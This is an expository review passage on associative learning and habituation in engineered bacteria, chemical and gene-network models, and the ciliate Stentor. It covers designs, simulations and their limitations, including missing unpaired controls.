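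These figures leave out dilution by growth. If the cells divided every 30 minutes, the same equations would give a memory of roughly two hours. Fernando and colleagues point out that daughter cells could inherit the association, depending on how much w₂ they receive.

The theoretical biologist Eva Jablonka accepted the model as associative learning in MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Bacteria to Behave* (2008). She reasoned that an event leaves a physical trace, which changes the threshold for later responses, but sensitization also fits that description. A better reason to call it associative learning is that food alone produces almost no w₂ in this model, because the repressor on the w₂ gene stays active until the bell signal arrives.

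The equations imply that the circuit could link food with a bell that comes just afterwards, but not with a bell that ends before the food arrives. This is because the output protein lingers for a few minutes after the food signal ends, whereas the bell signal leaves nothing behind. Animals usually learn better when the bell comes before the food.

A more serious limitation is that the designer has to choose the signals in advance. Fernando and colleagues reply that animals can't link every pair of stimuli either. But *Evolution of Associative Learning in Chemical Networks* (2012) explains that brains have the advantage that every synapse can use the same learning molecules, because synapses are in different places. In a chemical network without this spatial separation, each association probably needs its own set of molecules, and these must differ enough not to interfere with one another.

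### Many associations in one network

Sorek, Balaban and Loewenstein (2013), in *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds*, tried to get around this limitation by treating a stimulus as a pattern. In their model, each stimulus activates some of a cell's N receptors, much as a chord uses some of the keys on a piano. Each receptor has a matching bistable gene, which can be low or high. The learning rule for each gene is:

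| Unconditioned stimulus | Matching receptor | Effect on the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Active or inactive | Stays as it is |
| Present | Active | If low, switches to high with probability p |
| Present | Inactive | If high, switches to low with probability q |

In this model, random fluctuations switch the system between two states. The stimuli make one state slightly less stable, which greatly increases the rate of switching out of it because that rate depends exponentially on stability. Learning in the model therefore requires noise, although noise can destroy the memory of an ordinary toggle switch.

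Sorek and colleagues first simulated a single gene with one predefined conditioned stimulus. Three pairings with the unconditioned stimulus switched the gene to its high state, after which the conditioned stimulus alone triggered a response. The unconditioned stimulus was then presented alone, and the fourth presentation switched the gene back. In the version with many receptors, the response depends on how many active receptors have matching genes in the high state. After three patterns were paired with the unconditioned stimulus, the simulated cell responded more strongly to them than to two patterns it had not learned.

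The patterns share genes, so each new association partly overwrites the old ones. If p and q are near 1, the cell remembers only the latest pattern, and if they are tiny, it barely learns anything. To estimate the best compromise, suppose p and q are equal and small. Learning a pattern produces a signal of about p, which falls to about p·e^(−pk) after k more patterns. In a single cell, chance variation in the response is about 1/√N. The signal exceeds this only if p is larger than about 1/√N, so the memory lasts for about 1/p further patterns, or at most about √N.

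A large population can hold more associations than a single cell, even if its cells do not communicate. All the cells experience the same stimuli, but different genes happen to switch in each one, and adding up the cells' responses cancels out these differences. The remaining interference is only about √(p/N), so p can be as low as about 1/N, and the memory lasts through about N further patterns. With a hundred times as many genes, a single cell could hold about ten times as many associations and a population about a hundred times as many. This gain requires a particular balance among the parameters; otherwise, the population's capacity also grows only as √N.

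In this model, each cell learns within its own lifetime, and the population only makes the result easier to read. Sorek and colleagues estimate that a cell with no more than several tens of bistable genes could hardly store more than one or two associations. They also note that biologists have found or built each kind of part in *E. coli*. However, none of the engineered cells described here comes close to having dozens of matched receptors and switches.

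### Dividing the circuit between two strains

When one cell is given many new genes, their products can interfere with one another. In *Synthetic associative learning in engineered multicellular consortia*, Macia, Vidiella and Solé (2017) proposed dividing the work between two strains of *E. coli*. They simulated this system and left building it to future work.

The unconditioned signal is a chemical called aTc, and the conditioned signal is AHL, which some bacteria use to communicate. The output is green fluorescent protein. One strain, the "learning cell", contains a toggle switch. When both signals are present, the switch flips and the cell starts making a messenger molecule that diffuses to the other strain, the "producer". The producer always fluoresces in response to aTc, but it responds to AHL only if the messenger is also present.

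Macia and colleagues varied two production rates, each over four orders of magnitude. Depending on the rates, the simulated consortium never learned, learned but soon forgot, formed a lasting memory, or responded to AHL before any training. They found lasting memory over a broad range of values.

The trace is in one strain and the response is in the other, so here it makes sense to say that the consortium learns. But the equations do not include the strains' growth. In a real culture, one strain could outgrow the other, and the learned response would weaken even if every toggle switch kept its state.

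### Unlearning

A dog trained to salivate at a bell gradually stops if the bell keeps ringing without food, which psychologists call extinction. The designs differ a good deal in how they respond when the learned signal is repeated on its own.

| Design | Effect of repeating the conditioned signal alone | Another way to lose the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ghandi and colleagues | The link fades, and eventually all of B disappears | Molecules wash out of the tank |
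| Fernando and colleagues | The link strengthens if enough w₂ remains to trigger a response | w₂ decays over about 10.5 hours |
| Sorek and colleagues | No systematic change | The unconditioned signal comes alone |
| Macia and colleagues | No change once learning is lasting | The experimenter adds a pulse of IPTG |

Fernando and colleagues say their circuit shows extinction, but in their equations the memory is lost only with time. When a trained cell responds to the bell signal, it has both ingredients needed to make more w₂, so each successful test renews the memory. In the consortium, the cells can learn again after IPTG resets the toggle switch, but IPTG is a third chemical that an experimenter adds to erase the memory.

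A design without cells shows something closer to extinction. In *DNA Reaction System That Acquires Classical Conditioning*, Nakakuki, Toyonari and colleagues (2024) simulated a mixture of DNA strands that bind to and displace one another. After one pairing, the conditioned input alone produced a response 22% as large as the original response to the unconditioned input. The response then gradually shrank over nine presentations of the conditioned input alone. When the two inputs were instead given at separate times, the conditioned input produced no noticeable response afterwards, so the model also passes an unpaired control.

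### A Pavlovian circuit in living bacteria

*Using Sub-Network Combinations to Scale Up an Enumeration Method* (Xi and Ouyang, 2016) reports that Zhang and colleagues moved from designs to living cells in 2014, building a Pavlovian-like circuit in *E. coli* that worked in experiments. The circuit used two AND gates, one OR gate and a one-bit memory, which match the logic at the start of this section.

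The circuit shows that real molecules in a cell can link two signals in the Pavlovian sense. But its designers had already chosen the signals and built the possible connection between them, so during training the cells store just one bit of information, which is whether the signals have occurred together. They could not use the same circuit to learn about some other signal.

Xi and Ouyang also investigated how easily such a function arises in gene networks. They simulated all 19,683 ways of connecting three genes, each with 10,000 random sets of parameters. Only 101 networks could detect the pairing and remember it, which is the learning step, in more than 0.7% of the sets. They then combined good learning networks with networks for the response. Of the 46,624 combinations in which the two networks shared one gene, only 59 passed their test for the whole function.

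A working circuit can still be robust even if the success rate is low, because the parameter ranges covered several orders of magnitude. Fernando and colleagues, for example, report that their circuit tolerates changes of up to 25% in its parameters. But the results suggest that a randomly connected gene network is unlikely to have this particular ability, at least with so few genes.

### Bacteria trained to play tic-tac-toe

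In October 2026, Prakash, Varela and colleagues (2026), in *A genetically encoded local learning rule enables physical learning in engineered bacteria*, described strains of *E. coli* whose stored values changed through training and improved their results at tic-tac-toe. Each strain carries two plasmids. P1 has a gene for a red fluorescent protein, while P2 has genes for a green one and for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin. The stored value, or weight, is the fraction of P1:

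W = P1/(P1 + P2)

Each strain has its own inducer, a chemical that switches on its plasmid genes. If the inducer and a low dose of kanamycin are both present, cells with more copies of P2 make more of the resistance protein and grow faster, so the culture's average W falls over several hours. Without the inducer, the cells make little resistance protein, so having more P2 helps them much less and W changes little. Kanamycin can therefore serve as a shared punishment signal that mainly affects the strains whose inducers are present.

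For short exposures, Prakash and colleagues give this approximation:

ΔW ≈ −C·A(x)·Var(W)

A(x) is how strongly inducer x activates the genes, and C reflects the strength of the growth advantage. The variance matters because kanamycin can favour some cells over others only if the cells differ. Pooling data from eight kinds of strain gave an estimate of 0.665 for C·A. If W has a standard deviation of 0.2, its variance is 0.04, and one training cycle should lower its average by about 0.027. The data were consistent with this rule, but the researchers do not regard them as a confirmatory test.

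In the game, player X always opened in the centre and the bacteria played O. Each of the other eight squares had its own culture of mixed strains. An experimenter represented the board by adding the inducers for the squares X had taken, then measured red and green fluorescence. O's move was the available square with the highest score, according to a rule applied outside the cells. After a losing line of play, the experimenter gave kanamycin and the relevant inducers to the cultures that represented O's moves in it. The others grew without kanamycin.

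Over eight days of training, the proportion of possible lines of play in which O won or drew rose from 46% to 81%. The researchers calculated these figures by applying the measured weights to every possible line of play; the bacteria did not play all those games. The direct evidence for selective change is more modest: across seven board positions, the change in W was 0.11 lower in targeted cases than in untargeted ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.044 to 0.19). All seven positions came from a single experiment, which the researchers did not repeat independently.

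The bacteria's part in the training was limited to storing the weights and, through their growth, determining how much each weight changed. Before the experiment, a computer analysed the game and selected seven lessons. The experimenter decided which cultures to punish, and the outside rule determined the moves. Prakash and colleagues therefore call this supervised learning. They reserve the term "reinforcement learning" for a system that chooses its own actions and updates its behaviour using rewards or punishments.

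The plasmids divide unevenly between daughter cells, so some cells carry more P2 than others, and kanamycin favours those with more. The culture therefore changes through selection, without individual cells learning from the kanamycin. This resembles the survival of toxin-tolerant bacteria, except that the inducers determine which strains the selection acts on most strongly. Exposure to the two chemicals together leaves a lasting change, but this is not Pavlovian conditioning, because the inducer does not come to produce an effect that kanamycin had from the start.

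The weights persisted through several days of repeated transfers to fresh medium, though they drifted by amounts that varied between strains. Training can only lower them. To raise a low weight, an experimenter can mix the culture with a reference culture, but this pulls every weight towards the reference value and does not undo a particular round of training. Repeated training also uses up the available range of weights, and a cell that loses all its copies of one plasmid cannot pass that plasmid on.

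The researchers also simulated a harder task called XOR, in which the output should be on only when exactly one of two inputs is present. A two-layer network that started with favourable weights reached the right answers in 45 of 100 training runs, which differed only in the order of the examples. With realistic variation in its weights, a trained network was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

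*Operant conditioning of stochastic chemical reaction networks* (Arredondo and Lakin, 2022) presents designs for chemical networks that make random choices and adjust them in response to feedback, as reinforcement learning requires. These networks haven't been built either.

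## Can models of natural gene networks be conditioned without rewiring?

Engineers had to add genes to *E. coli* to make it link two signals. Michael Levin and his colleagues at Tufts University have looked for the same ability in the gene networks that cells already have. If such a network could learn, a doctor might change how it behaves by giving drugs in a particular order, without editing any genes. In Craig's interview *Michael Levin*, Levin compares genome editing to programming a computer in the 1940s, when people had to unplug and replug cables. He would rather find stimuli that get cells to change what they do. His group searched published mathematical models of natural networks, not living cells.

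### How to condition a set of equations

In 2021, Surama Biswas, Levin and two co-authors tried this on Boolean models, in which each gene is either on or off, and reported several kinds of memory. These models could not show gradual habituation or sensitization, because a gene's response could not get slightly weaker or stronger each time. The memories might also have been a by-product of the on/off simplification. Biswas, Clawson and Levin therefore repeated the search in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (2022), using 35 differential-equation models from BioModels, a public repository. Some of these models describe genes, while others describe proteins or metabolites.

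The researchers began the search by choosing three molecules in a model to serve as the unconditioned stimulus, the neutral stimulus and the response. They tried every possible assignment of these roles in every model, which meant 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 assignments for a model with ten molecules.

The researchers first ran each model undisturbed and recorded the highest and lowest level of each molecule. To stimulate a molecule, they held it for a while at 100 times its highest level or a hundredth of its lowest. They counted a response if the average level of the response molecule at least doubled or halved compared with the rest period just before. In a pretest, the unconditioned stimulus had to produce a response and the neutral stimulus none. They then trained the network with one or both stimuli and tested it again.

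The equations and their parameters stay the same throughout. Training can change only the concentrations, in the way that a long enough pulse moves a self-activating gene from its off state to its on state. Biswas and colleagues define five kinds of memory:

| Kind of memory | Training | Sign of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the unconditioned stimulus | Unconditioned stimulus alone | The response continues after the stimulus ends |
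| Pairing | Both stimuli together | The response continues after the stimuli end |
| Transfer | Unconditioned stimulus alone | The neutral stimulus now produces a response |
| Associative | Both stimuli together | The neutral stimulus now produces a response |
| Consolidation | Both stimuli together | The neutral stimulus produces no response at first, but does after a rest |

In one example of associative memory, the unconditioned stimulus was a rise in one molecule and the neutral stimulus was a fall in another. Before training, only the rise changed the level of the response molecule. After the researchers applied both stimuli at once, the fall alone was enough to change it, and the change lasted. A trained dog, by contrast, stops salivating some time after the bell. The simulated network seems to have moved into a new state and stayed there.

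The method does not depend on the model being about genes, and *Training Ecosystems* (2026) takes a similar approach to ecosystems.

### What the simulations found

Of the 35 models, 31 (89%) had at least one kind of memory, and three of the four models without memory had fewer than four molecules. This count is generous because a model qualifies if any one assignment of roles passes any one test. An ordinary latch, such as the toggle switch, would pass the test for memory based on the unconditioned stimulus.

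When Biswas and colleagues added random noise, 83% of the models kept their memories. The amount of memory rose by 20% on average, most noticeably for associative memory. The four models that gained the most all describe oscillating systems, such as the cell cycle or a circadian clock. The researchers suggest that noise may help oscillators form memories, but other oscillators in the set didn't show this gain. Noise could also raise the count by chance, if it pushes some borderline responses over the twofold threshold.

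They tested persistence only for memory based on the unconditioned stimulus, which 30 of the models had. After delays 10 and 100 times as long as the original one, 12 of these models had lost more than half of their memories, including eight that had lost all of them. Most of the loss came before the tenfold delay had passed. It isn't surprising that the remaining memories lasted, because an undisturbed model that has reached a new attractor stays there forever. These tests did not address how long an association lasts.

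When the researchers trained two associations one after the other, every network lost both. This is an important difference from animal learning, since a dog that has learned about a bell can go on to learn about a light. A plausible explanation is that each round of training moves the whole network into a different state. The second round would then move it out of the state that held the first association, and might leave it in one that holds neither.

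To look for habituation, the researchers stimulated one molecule six times, with longer stimulations and longer rests each time. The response had to shrink by a factor of at least 1.5 at every step, so the sixth response was at most about 13% of the first. All 27 models they could test had at least one pair of molecules that met this standard. The share of pairs that did so ranged from 1% to 50%. Sensitization, for which the response had to grow by the same factor each time, also appeared in 27 models.

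"Habituation" may be the wrong word for some of these cases. In the example that Biswas and colleagues describe in detail, the stimulated molecule never returns to its original level, so later stimulations are weaker, and this is why the response shrinks. The usual definition also requires the response to recover when the stimulus stops, and they did not test for that. They call this example a "hysteresis-like state".

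### Random networks can do it too

If evolution favoured networks that can learn, natural networks should learn better than random ones. Biswas and colleagues created 500 random ten-gene networks for comparison, matched to the natural ones on measures such as the number of links.

| Test | Models of natural networks | Random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Associative memory | No more common than in random networks | As common or more so |
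| The other four kinds of memory | More common | Less common |
| Habituation | 1–50% of pairs in each model | 10–20% of pairs on average; no significant difference (p = 0.15) |
| Sensitization | 1–50% of pairs in each model | Under 10% of pairs in most; significantly rarer |
| Two associations trained in sequence | Both lost | Both lost |
| Two associations trained at the same time | Two networks kept both, for some assignments of roles | About half kept both |
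| Memory after random changes to the links | More robust | Less robust |

The paper's abstract states that random networks "do not show similar memory behavior". This is fair for sensitization, but associative memory was the only kind that was no more common in natural networks than in random ones. Random networks were also better at holding two associations at once. Biswas and colleagues suggest that natural networks may have specialised in their biological functions and so have no capacity left for more memories. That could be true, but it makes the evolutionary argument hard to test, because the argument would then fit whether natural networks had more memory than random ones or less.

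Evolution may not explain the cases where the natural networks did better. The random networks all use the same standard equation with randomly drawn parameters, whereas the natural ones use a variety of equations that modellers wrote to reproduce behaviour that interested them. Several of the 35 natural models come from papers about bistable switches or biological clocks, and models of bistable switches have memory almost by design. The excess of memory might therefore reflect which models biologists choose to publish. A fairer comparison would keep each natural model's equations and shuffle its parameters. The test in which the researchers altered links at random comes closer to this and favours the natural networks, but it measures how well existing memories survive, not how common memories are.

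### Does the pairing do any work?

Biswas and colleagues do not describe an unpaired control. Their test for transfer memory uses the unconditioned stimulus alone, so it serves as a different kind of control, but their definition of associative memory does not require a network to fail that test.

This matters because a simple network could pass both. Suppose the response needs both the neutral stimulus and a switch protein that is initially off. The unconditioned stimulus turns the switch on, and it stays on. Before training, the neutral stimulus does nothing because the switch is off. After training with both stimuli, the neutral stimulus works, which looks like conditioning. But it would work just as well after the unconditioned stimulus alone, which an animal psychologist would call sensitization. The engineered circuits, by contrast, needed both food and bell to set the memory.

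The twofold threshold can also count a small change as conditioning. A neutral stimulus that raises the response 1.9-fold before training and 2.1-fold afterwards would count as having become a conditioned stimulus. A change in the resting level alone could also make a stimulus qualify. Suppose the neutral stimulus always brings the response molecule to a level of 10. If the molecule's resting level falls from 10 before training to 5 afterwards, the stimulus goes from having no effect to doubling the level.

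These problems would be easy to fix in a simulation. Researchers could give one copy of a network the two stimuli together, another copy the same stimuli far apart, and further copies each stimulus alone. If only the paired copy changed, and by a clear margin, "associative learning" would be a good description. Some networks might well pass this test, because the models contain many feedback loops, and some of these could be loops that only two simultaneous inputs can switch on.

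Some of the memories are probably just hysteresis, and the researchers largely accept this. They say self-sustaining feedback loops may explain the simple cases, and cite a model of MAPK, a protein that relays signals inside cells, which has such a loop. But they argue that an electronic latch works in a similar way and still counts as a memory. They also think feedback loops may be only one of several ways to store a memory.

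Another group, Sevlever, Waisman and colleagues (2025), supports the last point in *Persistent memory in network topologies following temporary stimuli*. They measured memory as the change that remains in a network after a temporary stimulus. They found that positive feedback sustains long-term memory, especially when it makes a circuit bistable, and that some kinds of negative feedback can erase it. But oscillating circuits could store information without any positive feedback, because a pulse can shift the timing of the oscillation.

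Hysteresis is a good enough reason to say that these models have memory in the broad sense, but determining whether they can learn that two stimuli go together requires the unpaired control.

### Are the pulses realistic?

The standard stimulus is 100 times the highest level that a molecule reaches when the model runs undisturbed. Few drugs or natural signals would raise a protein that far, so Biswas and colleagues repeated the tests at 10 and 50 times baseline. About half of the models (52%) kept the same number of memories, 10% lost some, and four models had 50% more. The researchers conclude that memory is robust to changes in stimulus strength.

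But even a tenfold increase may be too strong to be informative about ordinary doses, because Hill functions level off. If n = 2 and the signal's highest natural level equals K, doubling that level gives 80% of the maximum effect, a tenfold increase gives 99%, and a hundredfold increase gives 99.99%. If the models behave like this, 10 and 100 times baseline are practically the same stimulus, and testing increases of 20% or 50% would be more useful.

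Forcing a molecule to an extreme level can also break rules that a real cell has to follow. This might have happened in the MAPK model. MAPK can carry zero, one or two phosphate groups, and the cell adds or removes them one at a time. When the researchers raised the form with two phosphates in the simulation, the form with one phosphate also rose and kept rising after the stimulus ended, which they counted as memory. Models of such cycles often include only the conversions between forms, with no production or breakdown of the protein. If this model does the same, the stimulus added protein that the model could not remove, and that alone could keep the other forms high. Converting existing protein from one form to another, instead of adding more, would avoid this problem.

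### Causal emergence

Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, asked what training does to a network as a whole. They measured "causal emergence" in 29 models of natural networks before, during and after associative training. Roughly, a system has causal emergence if its whole state predicts its future better than its separate parts do. Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators*, a study of simulated chemistry before the origin of life, give this formula:

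Φʳ = I(X_t; X_{t+1}) − Σ_i I(X_t^i; X_{t+1})

X_t is the state of the whole system at time t, and X_t^i is the level of molecule i. The letter I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity gives about another. The formula takes the information the whole system gives about its next state and subtracts the information each part gives by itself.

For example, suppose two genes are each on or off at random. Gene A will be on at the next step if exactly one of the two is on now, and gene B's next state is a coin flip. Knowing the state of both genes gives one bit of information about the future, because it predicts A perfectly, but knowing only one gene's state gives none. Causal emergence is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. If each gene instead keeps its present state, the whole system gives two bits about the future, but each gene gives one of them alone, so causal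 emergence is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

If two genes are always in the same state, the formula subtracts the same information twice and can give a negative number. The full method handles such overlaps by sorting the information into separate components. The calculation becomes impractical with many molecules, so Pigozzi and Levin first divide them into two groups that share as little information as possible.

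*Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* explains that the extra predictive power measured as causal emergence comes from considering all the parts together, which is fully compatible with the parts determining everything the system does. The term "causal emergence" also covers several different quantities. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* lists three approaches to measuring it, so a result from one may not hold for the others.

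Pigozzi and colleagues report that training increased causal emergence in the natural networks. They sorted the networks by how their emergence responded to training and found five patterns. These patterns did not match the usual ways of classifying a network's structure and function, but they correlated with biological categories. The researchers conclude that learning can strengthen an agent that emerges over its parts, and suggest that evolution favours this. The journal, *Communications Biology*, published an erratum to the article on 23 February 2026, so the article's figures are best checked against it. Levin declared research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that aims to develop medical tools based on what it calls the basal cognition of molecular networks.

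Causal emergence may rise after training for reasons other than learning. Strong pulses can push a network into a new state in which its molecules may vary together differently, whether or not the network has linked two stimuli. In the origin-of-life study, causal emergence spiked even without training, in most of 100 simulated collections of molecules. Comparing paired with unpaired stimulation would help here too, by showing how much of the rise depends on the association.

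### Erasing memories and restoring drugs

A 2025 preprint, *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, reports that further stimuli can erase a trained network's memories, again without changing its links. An AI-guided search finds stimuli that delete particular memories. In the simulations, however, the gains in causal emergence remained after the memories were erased. The preprint describes this as a ratchet, in which learning integrates a network and forgetting does not reverse it. It also reports that networks with more causal emergence learn better. A more modest interpretation is that causal emergence reflects a network's past exposure to strong pulses and is a poor indicator of whether it still remembers anything.

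The main practical hope is to counter the loss of a drug's effect after repeated use, which Biswas and colleagues treat as a form of habituation. In 17 of their 27 models, they found at least one other molecule that could interrupt the decline when stimulated. They interrupted sensitization, which could correspond to side effects that get worse with each dose, in only 8 models, and usually for only a few pairs of molecules.

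The count of 17 successes may be too high. After the interrupting stimulus, the researchers stimulated the original molecule twice more and checked whether the response still fell by the required factor. As they describe the test, the response did not have to return to its original size. A response that had already reached its lowest level would also stop falling, so it would count as a success even though the drug being modeled still didn't work.

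They also propose using associative memory to avoid dangerous drugs. A doctor would give a harmful but effective drug together with a harmless one until the harmless one produced the same effect in the patient's cells on its own. *Methods for modulating the function of biological regulatory networks* (Levin and Biswas, 2022) is a patent application from Tufts for medical methods that use such memory.

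Both ideas work only if the state of a network stores the drug's effect. But a drug can also fail through natural selection, when only the tumour cells with a resistance mutation survive treatment. No sequence of stimuli would reverse the mutation, so a doctor would need to rule out selection before trying to retrain a network.

### Has anyone tested this in living cells?

Biswas and colleagues call the lack of experimental tests the most notable limitation of their study. They simulated each network in isolation, but a network in a cell interacts with thousands of other molecules and may behave differently. They suggest testing promising models in the laboratory. The later work on causal emergence and on erasing memories was also done in simulation, so none of these studies tested a predicted training schedule in a living cell.

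Levin did receive a grant to do this. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Re-training molecular networks*, the project ran from April 2022 to March 2026 and was to combine theory with biological experiments. The plan included a device and software for finding training schedules for any type of cell, with a focus on cancer, and a direct test of whether gene networks have a form of associative conditioning that people can exploit. The foundation says the models show at least six forms of learning, including operant conditioning, in which a learner changes its behaviour because of the consequences. But it says the medical promise depends on the discovery being "verified in the lab".

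Related laboratory work concerns memory without conditioning. Technology Networks' *How bacteria remember and inherit non genetic changes* describes a 2024 study by Adilson Motter and colleagues of irreversible changes in the regulatory network of *E. coli*. The researchers propose that disturbing one gene affects others, and that the network may not return to its earlier state. Motter's team is deactivating genes in bacteria to test this, and he expects that a change in temperature, nutrients or acidity could have a similar effect. If the experiments succeed, they will show that a natural gene network can retain and pass on a trace of a past event.

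A test of conditioning would need two stimuli at doses that cells can tolerate, and a response that researchers can track in single cells, such as fluorescence from a gene that the network controls. One culture would receive the stimuli together and another hours apart. The models could be useful even if many of their predictions are wrong, because researchers can't try every combination of drug pair, dose and schedule, and they can use simulations to help choose which to try first.

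## How does a single cell habituate?

Simulated gene networks habituate readily, but nobody knows whether real ones do. Some cells certainly habituate. Researchers have reported habituation in bacteria and slime moulds, and have studied it most closely in *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped organism that lives in ponds.

*Stentor* is a ciliate, a single-celled organism with rows of tiny beating hairs, and is big enough to see with the naked eye. It anchors itself to a surface and filters food from the water. If something jolts it, it contracts into a ball within a few milliseconds and then takes about a minute to stretch out again. Contracting probably protects it from predators, but a contracted cell can't feed, so a cell that contracted at every ripple would miss a lot of food. When mild jolts keep coming, most cells stop contracting.

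### Ten hallmarks

In 1966 Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed nine properties of habituation in vertebrates. Researchers revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth. Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues (2024), in *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning*, point out that researchers have properly tested few of these properties in ciliates. David Wood did much of the early work on habituation in the ciliate *Stentor*, beginning with a study in 1969.

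| Hallmark | What it means | Evidence in *Stentor* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Habituation | The response to a repeated stimulus falls to a plateau | Yes |
| 2. Spontaneous recovery | The response returns when the stimulus stops | Yes |
| 3. Potentiation | After recovery, a second series of stimuli works faster | Yes, but the explanation is open to dispute |
| 4. Frequency sensitivity | More frequent stimuli give faster or deeper habituation, and faster recovery | Recovery is faster; habituation is faster by the clock but not by the number of taps |
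| 5. Intensity sensitivity | Weaker stimuli give faster or deeper habituation | Yes |
| 6. Subliminal accumulation | Stimuli still have an effect after the response has levelled off, such as delaying recovery | Unsettled |
| 7. Stimulus specificity | The response to other stimuli remains | Yes |
| 8. Dishabituation | A different stimulus restores the response to the original one | Unsettled |
| 9. Habituation of dishabituation | That restoring effect weakens with repetition | Unsettled |
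| 10. Long-term habituation | Some effects last for hours, days or weeks | Hours, but not days |

There is good evidence that fatigue doesn't explain why *Stentor* responds less to repeated taps. Rajan and Marshall, in *Cellular cognition* (2024), note that a habituated cell still contracts when tapped hard or exposed to light. Repeated hard taps also produce little or no habituation, though they should tire the cell fastest because they cause the most contractions.

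Wood also made electrical recordings. A tap slightly changes the voltage across the cell membrane. If this change, called the receptor potential, is large enough, it triggers an action potential, a much larger electrical pulse that lets calcium into the cell and makes it contract. *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Makushok and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the receptor potential shrank during habituation while the action potential stayed almost the same. The change is therefore in how the cell senses the tap. Stimulating one part of the surface habituates the whole cell, so the cause can't be each receptor molecule adapting to its own stimulation.

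### A trace that leaks away

The simplest model of habituation is a leaky integrator. Let x be the trace of past taps just before the next one arrives. Each tap adds 1 to the trace, and a fraction d of the total is left by the time of the following tap:

x → (x + 1)·d

response = 1/(1 + x)

A fresh cell has x = 0 and a response of 1. With d = 0.5, the trace rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, approaching 1, so the response falls to 0.67, 0.57 and 0.53, approaching 0.5. If taps are more frequent, less of the trace leaks away between them, so d is larger. With d = 0.8, the trace climbs towards 4, and the response falls to 0.56, 0.41 and 0.34, approaching 0.2. When the taps stop, the trace drains away and the response recovers. This covers the first two hallmarks and half of the fourth.

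The fourth hallmark also requires the response to recover faster after frequent taps than after infrequent ones, but the model predicts the opposite. If taps a minute apart give d = 0.8, then taps about 3.1 minutes apart give d = 0.5. Frequent taps leave more trace, and because the trace always drains at the same rate, the cell takes longer to clear it. In the model, the response takes 17 minutes to return to 0.9 after frequent taps and 13 minutes after infrequent ones.

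A second, slower integrator after the first can fix this. The first now passes on a signal of 1/(1 + x), which builds up in the second as a slow trace. Frequent taps keep the first trace high, so each tap adds little to the slow trace. When taps are further apart, the first trace drains between them and each tap adds more. After the same number of taps, a cell tapped less often therefore has a larger slow trace and takes longer to recover.

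For the figures below, the slow trace gains a tenth of the signal at each tap and loses 0.5% per minute. The final response is the signal divided by one plus the slow trace.

| | Taps every minute | Taps every 3.1 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One integrator: response after many taps | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| One integrator: time to recover to 0.9 | 17 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Two integrators: response to the 60th tap | 0.09 | 0.17 |
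| Two integrators: response after an hour's rest | 0.53 | 0.40 |

With two integrators, the frequently tapped cell responds less at the end of training but more after an hour's rest, as the hallmark requires.

Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2024), in *Minimal motifs for habituating systems*, found the same thing with differential equations. With one unit, frequent stimuli caused stronger habituation but slower recovery. With two in series, the second slower than the first, they caused both stronger habituation and faster recovery. The basic model also fails on intensity, because a stronger stimulus leaves a larger trace and so causes more habituation, when it should cause less. To fix this, they added a step before the integrator that turns strong signals into weak ones, such as 2u/(1 + u²) for a stimulus of strength u. This leaves a stimulus of 1 unchanged but reduces a stimulus of 10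 to about 0.2.

Eckert and colleagues arrived at a similar design from biochemistry. The parts of their networks are proteins that enzymes switch between an inactive and an active form, for example by adding or removing a phosphate group. In their main model, a stimulus activates a response protein and a memory protein, and the memory protein inactivates the response protein. One such unit habituated and recovered easily, but an extensive search through its parameters never produced frequency sensitivity. They then joined two units and searched for parameters that made habituation faster for frequent stimuli and for weak ones. The best set gave these results, in arbitrary units of strength and time:

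| Stimulus strength | Time between stimuli | Stimuli needed to habituate | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 14 | 1,549 |
| 10 | 20 | 22 | 1,914 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 2,063 |
| 20 | 15 | 32 | 2,291 |
| 30 | 15 | 40 | 2,600 |

The second memory protein becomes inactive about 26 times more slowly than the first. Once the model met the hallmarks for frequency and intensity, the other hallmarks that involve a single stimulus (1, 2, 3, 6 and 10) appeared without further searching. Three other two-part networks also met all seven. This makes it plausible that ordinary signalling proteins could produce these seven hallmarks, though the proteins in the models are abstract and the researchers had to search for values that worked.

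Potentiation in the main model may only reflect incomplete recovery. After half the recovery time, the simulated cell needed 10 stimuli to habituate instead of 14, but the slow memory was still suppressing its response.

### Individual cells switch suddenly

In these models, the response shrinks a little with each stimulus. A real *Stentor* either contracts or doesn't, so Wood's smooth curves showed the share of a population that contracted. That share could fall smoothly even if each cell changed abruptly, as long as the cells changed at different times.

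Rajan and colleagues checked this by following individual cells. An electromagnet jerked the dish once a minute, 30 times, and the researchers noted from video whether each cell contracted. For each cell, they looked for the moment that best divided its record into a part with many contractions and a part with few. They found a statistically significant drop in contractions in 20 of 22 cells, and no sign of a second drop in any of them.

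This test did not settle the question by itself, because simulated cells that changed gradually sometimes seemed to drop suddenly too. The timing of the drops was better evidence. If a cell has the same chance of switching off in every interval, switching times follow a geometric distribution, in which most cells switch early and a few switch much later. The real cells fitted that distribution well (p = 0.93, where a low value would mean a poor fit), whereas the simulated gradual cells had clearly different timings. With gentler taps, the data were compatible with either gradual or sudden change.

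The researchers proposed a model with two states, one in which the cell usually contracts and another in which it seldom does. During tapping, habituated cells returned to the responsive state at a rate of only about 0.001 per minute. When the taps stopped for 15 minutes, 90% of the habituated cells became fully responsive again, which implies a rate of 0.15 per minute. A model with a fixed rate of return can't explain both rates. The researchers compare the cell to a watchdog timer, a device that resets every time a signal arrives and acts only when the signal has been missing for long enough.

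Cells tapped every 1.2 seconds habituated in less than 2.5 minutes, at least ten times faster than when tapped with the same force once a minute, but they needed more taps. *Stentor* therefore meets the first half of hallmark 4 if habituation is measured in minutes, but not if it is measured in number of stimuli, as Eckert and colleagues do.

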